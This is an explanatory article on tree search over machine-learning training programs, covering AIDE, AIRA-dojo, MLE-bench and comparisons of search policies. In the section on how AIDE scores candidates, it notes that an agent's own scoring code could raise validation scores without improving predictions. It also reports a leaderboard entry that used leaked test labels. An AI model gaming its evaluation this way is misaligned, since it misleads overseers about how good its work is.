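# Tree search over machine learning solutions, with real experiments as the search step

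## What does it mean to search with real experiments?

In tree search over machine learning solutions, an AI agent writes many versions of a program that trains a predictive model. It runs each version and uses the measured results to decide which one to develop next. The agent consists of a large language model and the software that executes its code. The method takes its structure from game-playing programs, which explore possible moves as the branches of a tree. A chess program can judge a position in a fraction of a millisecond, but this kind of agent has to run an experiment to judge each version.

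Suppose an agent receives ten thousand photographs of dogs, labelled by breed, and has a day to produce a program that names the breed in new photographs. It sets aside a tenth of the photographs and writes three programs. The first adapts an existing large image network and gets 84% of the set-aside photographs right. The second trains a small network from scratch and gets 61%. The third combines several large networks and runs out of memory after twenty minutes. (The numbers are invented.) The agent can now refine the 84% program, repair the crashed one, which might have been the best of the three, or write a fourth.

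Each node in the search tree is a candidate solution, which here is a complete program. A candidate's validation score is its result on the set-aside photographs. Its test score is its result on further photographs whose labels neither the agent nor the search may use. The test score is the true objective, but the search has to use the validation score as a stand-in. An operator produces a new candidate by drafting one from scratch, debugging a broken one, improving a working one, or combining two. The search policy is the rule that picks which candidate to work on next, and the proposal model is the language model that writes the code.

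Jiang, Schmidt and colleagues (2025), in *AIDE*, which describes an early and influential agent of this kind, write the goal as finding

$$s^* = \arg\max_{s \in S} h(s)$$

where $S$ is the space of possible programs and $h(s)$ is the score of program $s$, for example its validation accuracy. Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025), in *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning*, separated the search policy from the operators, so that an experimenter can change one and hold the other fixed.

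### Search in games, and training on what it finds

A game program represents the current position as the root of a tree and the positions one move away as the root's children, and so on down. The tree of a serious game is far too large to explore completely. Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) deals with this by repeated simulation. Each simulation walks down from the root until it leaves the explored part of the tree, adds the new position it has reached, plays the game from there to the end, often with random moves, and passes the result back up to every position on its path. The stretch played to the end is the playout. On the way down, the usual rule in position $s$ is to take the move $a$ with the largest value of

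$$\frac{r(s,a)}{n(s,a)} + c\sqrt{\frac{\log n(s)}{n(s,a)}}$$

Here $n(s)$ counts the visits to the position, $n(s,a)$ counts how often simulations took the move, and $r(s,a)$ is the sum of the results that followed. The first term is the move's average result. The second is a bonus for moves the search has rarely tried, weighted by the constant $c$. After the simulations, the program plays the move it explored most.

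Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, made this search part of a training method, expert iteration. One round has three steps:

1. A neural network proposes moves, each with a probability.
2. A tree search starts from those proposals, looks ahead, and usually arrives at a better choice than the network's first guess.
3. The network trains on the search's choices until it makes similar ones without searching.

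The next round's search starts from the improved network. In the board game Hex, a search guided by a trained network's proposals beat the same search without them in 97% of games. The guidance made the search about twice as slow, but doubling the number of simulations in the unguided search helped far less. With twice as many simulations, it won only 56% of games against the original unguided search.

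Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, used the same kind of loop for AlphaZero. Its network takes a position and returns move probabilities $\mathbf{p}$ and a prediction $v$ of the final result. The search returns better probabilities $\boldsymbol{\pi}$, the game eventually returns an actual result $z$, and training reduces the loss

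$$l = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^\top \log \mathbf{p} + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The first term pulls the prediction towards the real result, the second pulls the network's move probabilities towards those found by the search, and the third keeps the network's weights $\theta$ small. Starting from random play, AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, a world-champion chess program, after four hours of training.

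The general pattern is an amplify-then-distill loop, in which search gets better outputs from a model than it produces unaided, and training then teaches the model to produce such outputs directly. According to Anthony and colleagues, how fast the model learns depends on how far the search outperforms the bare network and how closely the retrained network matches the search.

### What changes when the search step is a training run

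The same loop can in principle search over training programs instead of chess positions, but each evaluation takes far longer. The Hex search ran 10,000 simulations in 0.3 seconds, and AlphaZero ran 800 simulations for a chess move in 40 milliseconds. *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) estimates that an agent running one experiment at a time evaluates roughly 1 to 20 candidates a day on compute-heavy tasks, because training and scoring a single candidate can take hours. At 20 a day, it would take 500 days to run as many evaluations as the Hex search ran simulations.

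An experiment's score is also less reliable than the result of a game. The rules of chess determine whether a finished game is a loss, a draw or a win. A validation score depends partly on evaluation noise, which includes the effects of random seeds, the choice of validation examples and occasionally a bug in the scoring code. Game search is noisy too, since one random playout is weak evidence about a position, but it can average over thousands of them. Silver and colleagues observe that the errors of AlphaZero's network tend to cancel out across a large subtree. An agent with twenty results for the day often has only one per candidate, so it can't average out the noise.

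The search also has no equivalent of a playout, in which a chess program plays on from an unfinished position to get a result. A candidate solution is already complete and has its own score, but that score doesn't show how good its descendants could be, which is what the search policy has to estimate. A crude first version of a strong idea may well score below a polished version of a weak one. The agent has no fast simulator for estimating the descendants' scores, so it must write the descendants and run them.

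Program search also differs from game search in its moves. AlphaZero's network spreads its probabilities over 4,672 encoded chess moves and masks out the illegal ones. In program search, a move is any edit to a program, from a new learning rate to a complete change of approach, and nobody can list them all. The bonus term in the MCTS rule ensures that a game search eventually tries every move from the root. A program search can try only the edits that the proposal model writes, so no search policy can select an idea the model never proposes.

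Automated machine learning (AutoML) ran experiments inside a search loop long before language models could write the code, and neural architecture search did the same for the layout of neural networks. In those methods, a person specifies in advance the model families, settings or network parts that the algorithm may combine. That takes expertise, and, as Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Pro² Agent*, such a search cannot readily introduce a new algorithm or alter a complete training system. Search over code does not have these limits, and it can draw on whatever the language model knows about similar problems. Jiang and colleagues reported that AIDE outscored 51% of human entrants on average across 16 competitions with tabular data, against 35% for the AutoML tool H2O. However, H2O had only ten minutes of search per task, so the gap is not a clean measure of the two approaches.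 Searching over code is also difficult because most conceivable programs do not work. When Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024), in *MLE-bench*, ran AIDE with OpenAI's model GPT-4o for up to a day per task, only 55% of the runs ended with a valid set of predictions.

### Two ways to train on the results

For language models, the distilling step has two main forms. One is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which adjusts the model's weights to make selected example outputs more probable, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. After a search over programs, the examples might be the candidates with the best validation scores. The model learns to imitate these and is not trained on the failures.

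Reinforcement learning (RL) uses the model's own attempts, bad ones included, and attaches a reward to each. The usual technique is the policy gradient, where "policy" means the model's probabilities over its outputs and has nothing to do with the search policy. In the basic version, REINFORCE, an attempt $y$ with reward $R$ moves the weights $\theta$ in the direction

$$(R - b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y)$$

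where $\pi_\theta(y)$ is the probability that the model gives to the attempt and $b$ is a baseline, such as the average reward of recent attempts. The gradient $\nabla_\theta$ points towards the weights that would make $y$ more likely. An attempt that beats the baseline therefore becomes more probable, one that falls short becomes less probable, and the size of the change grows with the difference. Nobody has to supply a good answer. On the other hand, the model gets a single number for a whole attempt, and any noise in that number passes into the update.

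Anthony and colleagues compared expert iteration with REINFORCE on Hex, starting both from the same network, and found that expert iteration learned stronger play faster and varied little from run to run. This result may not carry over to machine learning agents, because Hex has exact outcomes and its search takes little compute, and neither is true for these agents. Researchers have trained such agents with both SFT and RL. For example, *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026) uses on-policy RL, which trains the model on data generated by its current version.

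### MLE-bench

Much of the evidence about these searches comes from MLE-bench, which Chan and colleagues at OpenAI built from past competitions on Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the best predictive model for a dataset. They started with 5,673 completed competitions, screened 586 by hand and kept 75, covering data types including images, text, audio and tables. Kaggle often keeps test sets private even after a competition closes. In those cases, the team split the public training data, usually holding back a tenth as the new test set.

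An agent has 24 hours per competition, with one mid-range graphics processor in the standard setup. It may ask a server whether its file of predictions has a valid format, but the server does not return a score. One pass through all 75 tasks takes 1,800 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one graphics processor in use for one hour). Afterwards a grading program computes the test score and places it on the competition's final human leaderboard, using Kaggle's own thresholds for medals:

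| Teams in the competition | Bronze | Silver | Gold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–99 | Top 40% | Top 20% | Top 10% |
| 100–249 | Top 40% | Top 20% | Top 10 |
| 250–999 | Top 100 | Top 50 | Top 10, plus 1 per 500 teams |
| 1,000 or more | Top 10% | Top 5% | Top 10, plus 1 per 500 teams |

The headline figure is the medal rate, the share of runs that reach at least bronze. It is easy to grasp but coarse. Bronze means finishing ahead of about 60% of the teams in a small competition and about 90% in a large one, and a run that just misses counts the same as a run that produced nothing. Hambardzumyan and colleagues therefore prefer the percentile rank,

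$$P = \frac{N - R}{N - 1} \times 100$$

for an agent that would have placed $R$th among $N$ entries. An agent that climbs from the 5th to the 55th percentile on a hard task has improved a great deal, and its medal rate has not moved.

Because the full benchmark is expensive to run, many experiments use a subset. MLE-bench Lite consists of the 22 low-complexity tasks, meaning that an experienced engineer could produce a sensible solution to each in under two hours, not counting training time. MLE-bench-30 is harder, with 5 low, 20 medium and 5 high-complexity tasks. In its system card for the model GPT-5.2-Codex (2025), OpenAI says it picked 30 of the "most interesting and diverse" competitions within limits on size and time. The choice of subset changes the scores a lot. On the leaderboard in OpenAI's *MLE-bench* code repository, the agent AIRA-dojo with the model o3 has a medal rate of 55%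 on Lite and 32% on all 75 tasks.

Medal rates on the full benchmark have risen fast. The best agent that Chan and colleagues tested in 2024, AIDE with the model o1-preview, won medals in 16.9% of its runs. In November 2026 Chen and colleagues reported 70.7% in 24 hours and 76.0% in 48. The leaderboard also has a February 2026 entry at 77.8%, but its developers disclosed that their agent uses leaked test labels. Several tasks have such leaks. In one Lite competition, about requests for free pizza, a column in the data reveals the outcome and makes perfect prediction trivial.

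A language model may also have seen the competitions and their winning solutions in training, since the competitions and many of the solutions are public. Chan and colleagues tested GPT-4o for this effect. They measured its familiarity with each competition by the probability it gave to the text of the web page and most popular discussion posts, and found no correlation with performance. They also rewrote all 75 task descriptions to hide where the tasks came from, and the medal rate was 8.4%, against 8.5% with the original descriptions. These results are decent evidence about one model from 2024 that won few medals, but Chan and colleagues don't guarantee that they hold for later models.

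Newer checks have mostly looked for copying. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) compares an agent's code with 1,350 real solutions to 30 of the competitions and reports that they are about as similar as code by independent programmers would be. In *MLE-STAR* (2025), a language model compared an agent's final programs with top discussion posts and judged all the programs sufficiently novel. Neither check would catch an agent that recalls which kind of network won and writes fresh code for it. Exposure may also be getting worse in general. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) found across 20 benchmarks that some base models (models before any fine-tuning) reproduce complete test questions and their reference answers.

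*AgentGA* (2026) sensibly suggests reading Kaggle scores as the performance of a system with whatever public knowledge its model already carries, rather than as a measure of solving each task from scratch. On that reading, a comparison between two search methods that use the same model is more informative than either method's medal rate alone, since both start with the same public knowledge. Even that comparison is not fully reliable, because a method that samples more candidates from the model has more chances to produce a remembered solution.

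## How does AIDE decide what to try next?

AIDE chooses its next experiment with a fixed rule of about thirty lines of code. The language model writes every program but doesn't help decide which one to develop. *MLE-World* (Ko, Wang et al., 2026) describes AIDE as the reference agent of MLE-bench and the base of most later agents of its kind, so much of the newer work consists of changes to this rule.

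AIDE searches for the program $s$ with the highest score $h(s)$. Jiang and colleagues treat $h$ as stateless, meaning that a program's score depends only on the program, not on what the agent tried before it. The agent can therefore compare a program from step 3 with one from step 300 and go back to either without replaying the steps in between.

To compute $h(s)$, AIDE runs the candidate program, which trains a model, scores it on a held-back part of the training data and prints the result. A second language model reads the printed output, judges whether the run failed and extracts the score. If the program crashes or prints no score, AIDE marks it as broken. Since each candidate contains its own scoring code, a mistake in that code can raise $h(s)$ without improving the predictions. Two candidates may also hold back different examples. The prompt for new drafts includes an instruction to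 keep the evaluation the same, but no other part of the system enforces it.

### The algorithm, line by line

AIDE's main loop has six steps:

1. Start with an empty solution tree $T_0$ and an empty program $s_0$, which serves as the first base program $s$.
2. Write a new program from the base program and a summary of the tree: $s_n = f(s, \Sigma(T_{n-1}))$.
3. Run the new program and get its score: $v_n = h(s_n)$.
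4. Add the program and its score to the tree as a node, with an edge from the base program.
5. Choose the next base program: $s = \pi(T_n)$.
6. After $N$ rounds of steps 2 to 5, return the program with the highest score.

The coding operator $f$ calls the proposal model to draft, debug or improve a program, with a separate prompt for each task. A draft is an edit to the empty program $s_0$, so the same line of the algorithm handles both new ideas and refinements. The search policy $\pi$ is the fixed rule. Step 3 takes most of the time.

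The summary $\Sigma(T)$ lists the ideas behind earlier attempts, their scores, and details such as hyperparameter settings (choices made before training, like the learning rate). It leaves out the code and full logs, so the only complete program in the prompt is the one the model has to edit.

AIDE chooses its final solution using the same validation scores that guided the search, and does not test that solution on fresh data. When Chan and colleagues ran AIDE for 100 hours per competition, its medal count sometimes fell over time. They attributed this to AIDE's "imperfect" method of selecting its best attempt.

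### Draft, debug or improve

The search policy starts by having the model write programs from scratch until the tree contains a set number of drafts. The prompt calls for a short plan followed by a single-file program, and encourages a simple solution that differs from earlier drafts. The documented defaults for Weco AI's *AIDE ML*, the public version of the code, are 5 drafts in a run of 20 steps, with GPT-4 Turbo as the proposal model.

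Once the drafts exist, the policy chooses at random between debugging and improving, with a default debugging probability of 0.5. To debug, AIDE picks a random broken program that has no children yet and gives the model that program's code and error output. Each broken program gets only one direct repair. If the repair also fails, the next attempt starts from the failed repair. A maximum debugging depth, 3 by default, stops AIDE from continuing such a chain indefinitely.

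In all other cases, AIDE greedily improves the working program with the best score. If no program works yet, it writes another draft.

*Illuminating LLM Coding Agents* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) shows a repair from a real 30-step run. The program at step 8 crashed because it called XGBRegressor, a model from a library that wasn't installed on that computer. The program at step 11 used GradientBoostingRegressor instead, a similar model that was available. The best program in the run came at step 28.

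Chan and colleagues changed these settings for MLE-bench, setting the debugging probability to 1 and the maximum depth to 20, and allowing up to 500 candidates in 24 hours. They also counted a program as broken if it failed to write a file of predictions. A debugging probability of 1 makes AIDE repair whatever it can before it improves anything, so its MLE-bench scores come from a search with somewhat different priorities from the default.

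### Why change one thing at a time?

The improvement prompt instructs the model to make exactly one "atomic" change, such as using a different optimizer (the procedure that adjusts a network's weights) or a new way of preparing the data. If the model made both changes at once and the score rose by two points, the new data preparation might have raised the score by five points while the new optimizer lowered it by three. The agent would keep both changes and record them both as improvements in its summary.

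If the new program $s'$ differs from its parent $s$ in one respect, then

$$h(s') - h(s)$$

estimates the effect of that one change. The summary can then pass a usable finding to later prompts, including prompts for programs on other branches.

This estimate is only as reliable as the two scores in it. If retraining the same program with a new random seed changes its score by a point, a half-point gain is not evidence of an improvement. AIDE normally runs each program once, so it can't measure this variation.

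Making one change at a time also makes some improvements hard to reach. A larger network may need a lower learning rate, and with the old rate it may score worse than the network it replaces. Under the greedy rule, AIDE will not build on that worse program, so it may never try the combination that works. Jiang and colleagues report a related weakness on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks from the evaluation group METR, where AIDE fell short when one improvement took several steps. However, AIDE only instructs the model to make one change. The model writes out the whole program each time, and AIDE does not check how much of it has changed.

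### An invented search

The following search continues the dog-breed example. All scores are invented, and the agent writes three drafts instead of five to keep the tree small.

| Step | Operator | Starts from | What the program does | Validation score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Draft | – | Adapts an existing large image network | 84% |
| 2 | Draft | – | Trains a small network from scratch | 61% |
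| 3 | Draft | – | Combines several large networks | Crash (out of memory) |
| 4 | Improve | 1 | Adds randomly flipped and cropped photographs | 87% |
| 5 | Improve | 4 | Uses larger images | 86% |
| 6 | Improve | 4 | Uses a different optimizer | 85% |
| 7 | Debug | 3 | Processes fewer photographs at a time | 88% |
| 8 | Improve | 7 | Adds randomly flipped and cropped photographs | 90% |

At step 4 the random draw rules out debugging, so AIDE improves the best working program, candidate 1. The result, candidate 4, scores 87% and becomes the new best. Steps 5 and 6 both start from candidate 4, and neither beats it. The branch has stalled, but the rule doesn't check for this. With no broken program in the tree, AIDE would keep trying single changes to candidate 4 until one beat 87% or the budget ran out.

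At step 7 the random draw selects debugging, so AIDE repairs candidate 3, the only broken program. The repaired version, candidate 7, scores 88%, the best result so far. At step 8 there are no broken programs left, so AIDE improves candidate 7. The summary shows that flipped and cropped photographs added three points on the other branch, so the model tries them here too. The result is candidate 8, which AIDE returns.

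The search found its best branch partly by luck. It skipped debugging on three random draws in a row, which happens one time in eight, and more such draws could have used up the budget. With Chan and colleagues' settings, the repair would have come at step 4.

The crash also helped candidate 3. If that candidate had run at the first attempt and scored 80%, the rule would have left it untouched, like candidate 2, because candidate 1 already had 84%. The rule gives another chance to ideas that crash, but usually not to ideas that work badly at first.

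Something similar happens in real searches. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) plots the first 60 candidates of a pared-down AIDE on a programming-contest task, and nearly all of them descend from one draft. This agent was the starting point for a system that rewrites an agent's code and keeps the rewrites that perform best. The system's final agent divides its search among several drafting strategies.

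### Why not keep everything in one prompt?

Many agents have no separate search policy. In ReAct, a common design for language-model agents, the software adds each action and its result to the prompt, and the model chooses the next action based on the entire history. This suits tasks in which each action changes the situation for the next, such as navigating a website.

If an agent keeps every program and log in its prompt, the prompt may hold fifty programs and their logs after fifty machine learning experiments. Eventually it exceeds the model's context window, the amount of text that the model can read at once. To return to the program from step 12, the model also has to find it among everything that came later. AIDE keeps the programs in a tree outside the prompt and retrieves only the one it needs.

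However, the summary may drop something useful. For example, a training log might show that a network was still improving when training stopped. If the summary omits this, later calls to the model won't include the evidence that longer training could help.

A summary can still make prompts long. In AIDE's public code, the summary gains an entry with each working candidate. Srikanth and colleagues started from a pared-down AIDE that included the full history of candidates and their output in every drafting and improvement prompt. Their final agent instead uses a compact summary of the first program and recent candidates, which made its prompts about 7 times shorter on MLE-bench and about 50 times shorter on two other benchmarks. Shorter prompts leave more of a fixed budget for experiments.

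AIDE also differs from general-purpose agents in that its outer loop, rather than the model, determines when a run ends. Chan and colleagues compared AIDE with two such agents, OpenHands and MLAB, in which the model works through a series of tool calls. Both tended to finish early, sometimes within minutes, although their instructions were to use the full 24 hours. MLAB also filled its context window by opening files thousands of lines long. AIDE's outer loop kept prompting the model for improvements until it reached the time limit or the maximum number of candidates.

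### The early results

Weco AI, the company behind AIDE, released its first results in April 2024. They include the comparison with H2O on 16 fairly simple tabular competitions, which Jiang and colleagues chose from a collection of 63. AIDE, running on GPT-4 Turbo, outscored 51.4% of the human entrants on average, compared with 41.2% for a person working with ChatGPT, 35.3% for H2O and 32.3% for the general-purpose agent AutoGPT. AIDE's results ranged from 13% to 92% across the 16 competitions, and it beat the median entrant in half of them. Its average across all 63 competitions was 48.2%.

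The conditions differed in more than H2O's ten-minute limit. The person using ChatGPT gave it instructions until it produced a valid submission and then handed that in, while AIDE kept refining programs that already worked. Part of AIDE's lead over the person may come from continuing past the first usable answer, which the person could also have done.

The competitions were also comparatively easy. Eleven of the 16 have names that include "playground", Kaggle's label for practice competitions. Chan and colleagues estimate that the models available when Weco AI announced AIDE would beat the median entrant in only about 10% of MLE-bench competitions.

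MLE-bench gave a better comparison, because every agent had the same hardware and a limit of 24 hours. These are the 2024 results on all 75 tasks:

| Agent | Model | Valid submission | Above human median | Medal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE | o1-preview | 82.8% | 29.4% | 16.9% |
| AIDE | GPT-4o | 54.9% | 14.4% | 8.7% |
| AIDE | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 51.1% | 12.9% | 7.6% |
| AIDE | Llama 3.1 405B | 27.3% | 6.7% | 3.0% |
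| OpenHands | GPT-4o | 52.0% | 7.1% | 4.4% |
| MLAB | GPT-4o | 44.3% | 1.9% | 0.8% |

With GPT-4o, AIDE won about twice as many medals as OpenHands while producing nearly the same share of valid submissions. Its advantage must therefore come mostly from the quality of those submissions. But AIDE also used far more of its 24 hours, and its developers had written its prompts for Kaggle competitions, so the result does not isolate the effect of the tree search. The model also mattered, since replacing GPT-4o with o1-preview nearly doubled AIDE's medal rate.

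The largest difference is on MLE-bench Lite, where Jiang and colleagues report a medal rate of 36.4% for o1-preview with AIDE and 7.6% without it. That gap is too large to put down to chance. With AIDE, the share of valid submissions also rose from 63.6% to 92.4%, and the share of results above the human median from 13.6% to 59.1%.

Fewer failed submissions explain only a small part of the increase in the medal rate. Without AIDE, about 12% of valid submissions won medals. At that proportion, raising the valid share to 92.4% would have brought the medal rate to only about 11%, so AIDE must also have improved the programs that already worked.

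It is harder to say which part of AIDE improved them. Jiang and colleagues do not describe how o1-preview ran without AIDE, including how many programs it could write or whether it saw their scores. Adding AIDE may have given the model more attempts, error messages and specialised prompts, as well as a search tree. A fairer test of the tree would compare AIDE with best-of-N, in which the same model writes the same number of programs independently and the one with the best validation score is kept. If best-of-N also had AIDE's prompts and debugging step, the remaining difference would measure what AIDE gains by building on its best program.

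## Does a more elaborate search rule find better solutions?

In the controlled tests so far, replacing AIDE's greedy search policy with a more elaborate one has improved results only slightly. Better operators and a better computing setup have each helped more. This is surprising because tree search and evolutionary search are meant to keep a search from getting stuck on one branch, as AIDE's can.

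### Greedy, tree and evolutionary search

Toledo and colleagues compared all three approaches in AIRA-dojo, their software framework for running such agents. Their greedy agent follows AIDE's policy. All the agents score candidates by five-fold cross-validation. The program splits the training data into five parts and trains five times, leaving out a different part each time. The validation score is the average result on the parts left out. At the end, every agent returns the candidate with the highest validation score.

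Their tree search adapts MCTS, the method from game programs. One round has four steps:

1. Start at the root and keep moving to the child with the highest UCT value (defined below) until reaching a program with no children.
2. Write five new programs from it. If one crashes, try to repair it, for up to ten programs or twelve hours.
3. Run the new programs and take their validation scores as their values. There is no playout.
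4. Add each score to the running average of every program above it in the tree.

UCT stands for "upper confidence bounds for trees". For a program $v$ with parent $u$, the formula is almost the same as in game search, with validation scores in place of game results:

$$\text{UCT}(v) = Q(v) + c\sqrt{\frac{\log N(u)}{N(v) + \varepsilon}}$$

Here $Q(v)$ is the average score of $v$ and its descendants, $N$ counts the scores that went into a program's average, and $\varepsilon$ is a small number that prevents division by zero. The constant $c$ again weights the bonus for rarely tried branches. Some tasks are scored by accuracy and others by an error with no upper limit, so the agent rescales all scores so that the worst so far is 0 and the best is 1. One value of $c$ can then work for every task.

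Take the invented dog-breed search after six steps, but suppose that candidate 3 ran at the first attempt and scored 80%. The greedy policy would ignore it. These are the UCT values of the three branches for the three values of $c$ that Toledo and colleagues tried:

| Branch | Validation scores | Average, rescaled | $c = 0$ | $c = 0.25$ | $c = 0.75$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate 1 | 84%, 87%, 86%, 85% | 0.94 | 0.94 | 1.11 | 1.44 |
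| Candidate 2 | 61% | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| Candidate 3 | 80% | 0.73 | 0.73 | 1.07 | 1.73 |

With $c = 0.75$, the search moves to candidate 3 at once. With $c = 0.25$, the default, it stays with candidate 1 for another round. If the five new programs from that round score about the same as the earlier ones, candidate 3 then overtakes candidate 1, by 1.12 to 1.07.

The average $Q$ suits games better than it suits this problem. In a game, it estimates the expected result of a move. In this search, only the best program counts, and a branch's average falls when the model tries several risky changes, even if one of them is excellent.

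The evolutionary agent keeps a population of programs instead of searching a tree. It picks parents with probability proportional to their rescaled scores, writes new programs from them, and replaces the weakest members. It either improves a single parent or uses crossover. In crossover, the proposal model receives the full code of two programs and has to combine their best parts, such as the network from one and the data preparation from the other.

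This way of picking parents is much less greedy than AIDE's. If the population consists of the five best dog-breed programs, the 87% program has a 22% chance of being picked, and the 80% program still has a 16% chance.

### Changing one part at a time

In the main comparison, Toledo and colleagues ran each agent on the 22 tasks of MLE-bench Lite, 20 times per task with the open model DeepSeek-R1 and 10 times with OpenAI's o3. Each run had 24 hours and one H200 graphics processor.

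They first kept AIDE's operators and changed the search policy. Tree search gave nearly the same medal rate for all three values of $c$, and evolutionary search brought no improvement either. Removing AIDE's memory, the summary of earlier attempts in each prompt, also made almost no difference, although the summary is AIDE's only way to carry a finding from one branch to another.

One possible explanation is that the model proposes much the same changes whichever program it starts from, so the choice of program hardly matters.

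Toledo and colleagues then rewrote the operators in three ways:

- **Complexity:** The prompt asks for a minimal change to a program with fewer than two children, and for more ambitious changes as the number of children grows.
- **Memory:** When drafting or improving, the model sees only the earlier attempts that started from the same program. When debugging, it sees the whole chain of failed repairs, so that it doesn't undo one fix with the next.
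- **Reasoning:** The prompt encourages the model to reason at length before it answers, and its outputs became about twice as long.

The medal rates on MLE-bench Lite were:

| Search policy | Operators | Model | Environment | Medal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | AIDE's | DeepSeek-R1 | AIRA-dojo | 39.8% |
| Greedy | New | DeepSeek-R1 | AIRA-dojo | 45.5% |
| MCTS | New | DeepSeek-R1 | AIRA-dojo | 47% |
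| Greedy | AIDE's | o1-preview | Original | 35.2% |
| Greedy | AIDE's | o1-preview | AIRA-dojo | 45.9% |

The new operators added 5.7 points under the same greedy policy, and tree search added another 1.5. Toledo and colleagues plot 95% confidence intervals for these results without printing the numbers, but they give a standard error of 1.5 points for a later greedy run with 20 seeds on the same tasks. If the errors here were similar, the gain from the operators is about 2.7 times the standard error of the difference, which is fairly convincing. The gain from tree search is less than one standard error and could easily be chance. Gold medals also show no clear advantage for tree search, since the greedy agent won slightly more of them with DeepSeek-R1 and slightly fewer with o3.

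However, operators and search policy overlap somewhat. The complexity setting leads the model to make bolder changes to programs that the search has returned to often. This is a form of exploration, though it is implemented in the prompt rather than in the rule for choosing programs.

The largest gain in the table, 10.7 points, came from moving the same agent and model into AIRA-dojo. Some of it may be due to hardware, since the H200 is far more powerful than the mid-range processor in the standard MLE-bench setup. Small engineering problems also reduced the number of medals. The greedy agent with o3 later reached a medal rate of 55.0%, after the team improved the file system, stored downloaded models locally to avoid rate limits, and had o3 reason for longer.

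Hambardzumyan and colleagues object that evaluation noise confounds the finding about search policies. A policy that chooses carefully between branches gains little if the scores it relies on are misleading. The scores were misleading enough that choosing each final program by its test score instead would have raised medal rates by 9 to 13 points. The experiment shows that elaborate policies add little when scores are noisy, but it doesn't show what they would add with better scores.

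Toledo and colleagues also show that the ranking of agents can change when each one runs only a few times. They recommend at least 10 runs per task and preferably 20. Much of the later evidence is based on three runs or fewer.

### A simple hill-climber on research code

Zou, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *FML-bench*, compared six agents on a different kind of problem. Each of their 18 tasks starts from a working research codebase, and the agent has to improve on it. The tasks cover ten areas, including privacy, fairness and learning from few examples. Every agent used GPT-5.4 and the same code editor, and had 100 experiments per run, with three runs per task. For a measure where higher is better, the improvement is

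$$\frac{\max(0,\; s - s_0)}{|b - w|}$$

where $s$ is the agent's test score, $s_0$ is the score of the original code, and $b$ and $w$ are the best and worst possible scores. Raising accuracy from 60% to 70% therefore counts as 0.10.

| Agent | Search policy | Mean improvement |
|---|---|---|
| The AI Scientist v2 | Tree search in four stages, best program first | 0.193 |
| Autoresearch | Greedy hill-climbing | 0.192 |
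| AIDE | Greedy, with random repairs | 0.178 |
| OpenEvolve | Evolutionary, with several populations | 0.151 |
| The AI Scientist v1 | Separate ideas, each developed in a single line | 0.132 |
| AIRA | MCTS | 0.132 |

Autoresearch is even simpler than AIDE. It holds one program rather than a tree of programs it could return to. It keeps a change if the validation score improves and otherwise discards it.

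The near-tie at the top looks robust. Zou and colleagues had to put three of the tasks on a different scale because those tasks have no worst possible score. Without them, The AI Scientist v2 averages 0.161 and Autoresearch averages 0.162.

The order lower in the ranking is less certain. On one privacy task, the top three agents improved by 0.48 to 0.58 and the other three by at most 0.03. Without that task, Autoresearch's lead over OpenEvolve shrinks from 0.041 to 0.012. Each agent also used its own prompts and memory, so AIRA's last place isn't evidence against MCTS in particular.

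Zou and colleagues suggest that greedy search works well when opportunities for improvement are dense, meaning that many small changes raise the score. When opportunities are sparse, a greedy agent gets stuck, and an agent with several branches is more likely to find an improvement. They split the tasks into a dense half and a sparse half, and ranked the six agents and a seventh of their own on each. Autoresearch came first on the dense half with 0.349 and sixth on the sparse half with 0.035. The AI Scientist v2 scored 0.067 on the sparse half.

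The idea is plausible, but the data support it only weakly. Zou and colleagues calculated each task's density from the improvements that these same agents had found, and they divided the tasks after seeing the results. A single task, recognising coloured digits, also accounts for about 60% of the gap between Autoresearch and The AI Scientist v2 on the sparse half. The AI Scientist v2's result on that task was 0.245, with a spread of 0.182 between runs.

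The seventh agent, AdaptiveSearch, was an attempt to test this explanation. It begins like Autoresearch, but if 50 experiments in a row bring almost no progress, it continues with up to three branches from the best programs found so far. Its mean improvement was 0.208, the highest of the seven.

This lead is small, and it was measured on the same 18 tasks that the idea came from. AdaptiveSearch also uses a constant for each task, which Zou and colleagues took from the earlier runs. Its prompts change when it branches, because each branch has to begin with a different kind of method, so the gain could come from that instruction rather than from the branching. A better test would use new tasks and estimate their density before the comparison.

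### Operators that take several steps

If the operators matter more than the search policy, the next step is to make them more capable. In AIRA-dojo, each operator was a single call to the language model, which had to write the whole program without running anything. In its successor, AIRA2, Hambardzumyan and colleagues replaced each call with a ReAct agent that can inspect the data, try an idea on a small scale, read the error messages and fix its code before it submits a candidate.

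An evolutionary search policy chooses the parents in both versions. It uses ranks instead of scores, because the size of a score difference means different things on different tasks. In a population of $N$ programs, the one in place $r$, counting from the best, gets the weight

$$w_r = (N + 1 - r)^{1/T}$$

A program's chance of becoming a parent is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights. A low temperature $T$ makes the choice greedier. Hambardzumyan and colleagues used $T = 0.2$, which gives the best of ten programs a 45% chance and the second best 27%. The policy uses crossover 15% of the time.

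The results below are percentile ranks on MLE-bench-30, with standard errors. Each version ran three times per task, using Gemini 3.0 Pro and eight parallel workers.

| Version | 3 hours | 24 hours | 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-step operators | 59.9 ± 3.6 | 71.8 ± 3.5 | 76.0 ± 3.4 |
| Single-turn operators | 54.4 ± 3.7 | 68.6 ± 3.6 | 73.7 ± 3.6 |
| Multi-step operators, no evolution | 54.7 ± 3.6 | 64.0 ± 3.5 | 65.2 ± 3.5 |

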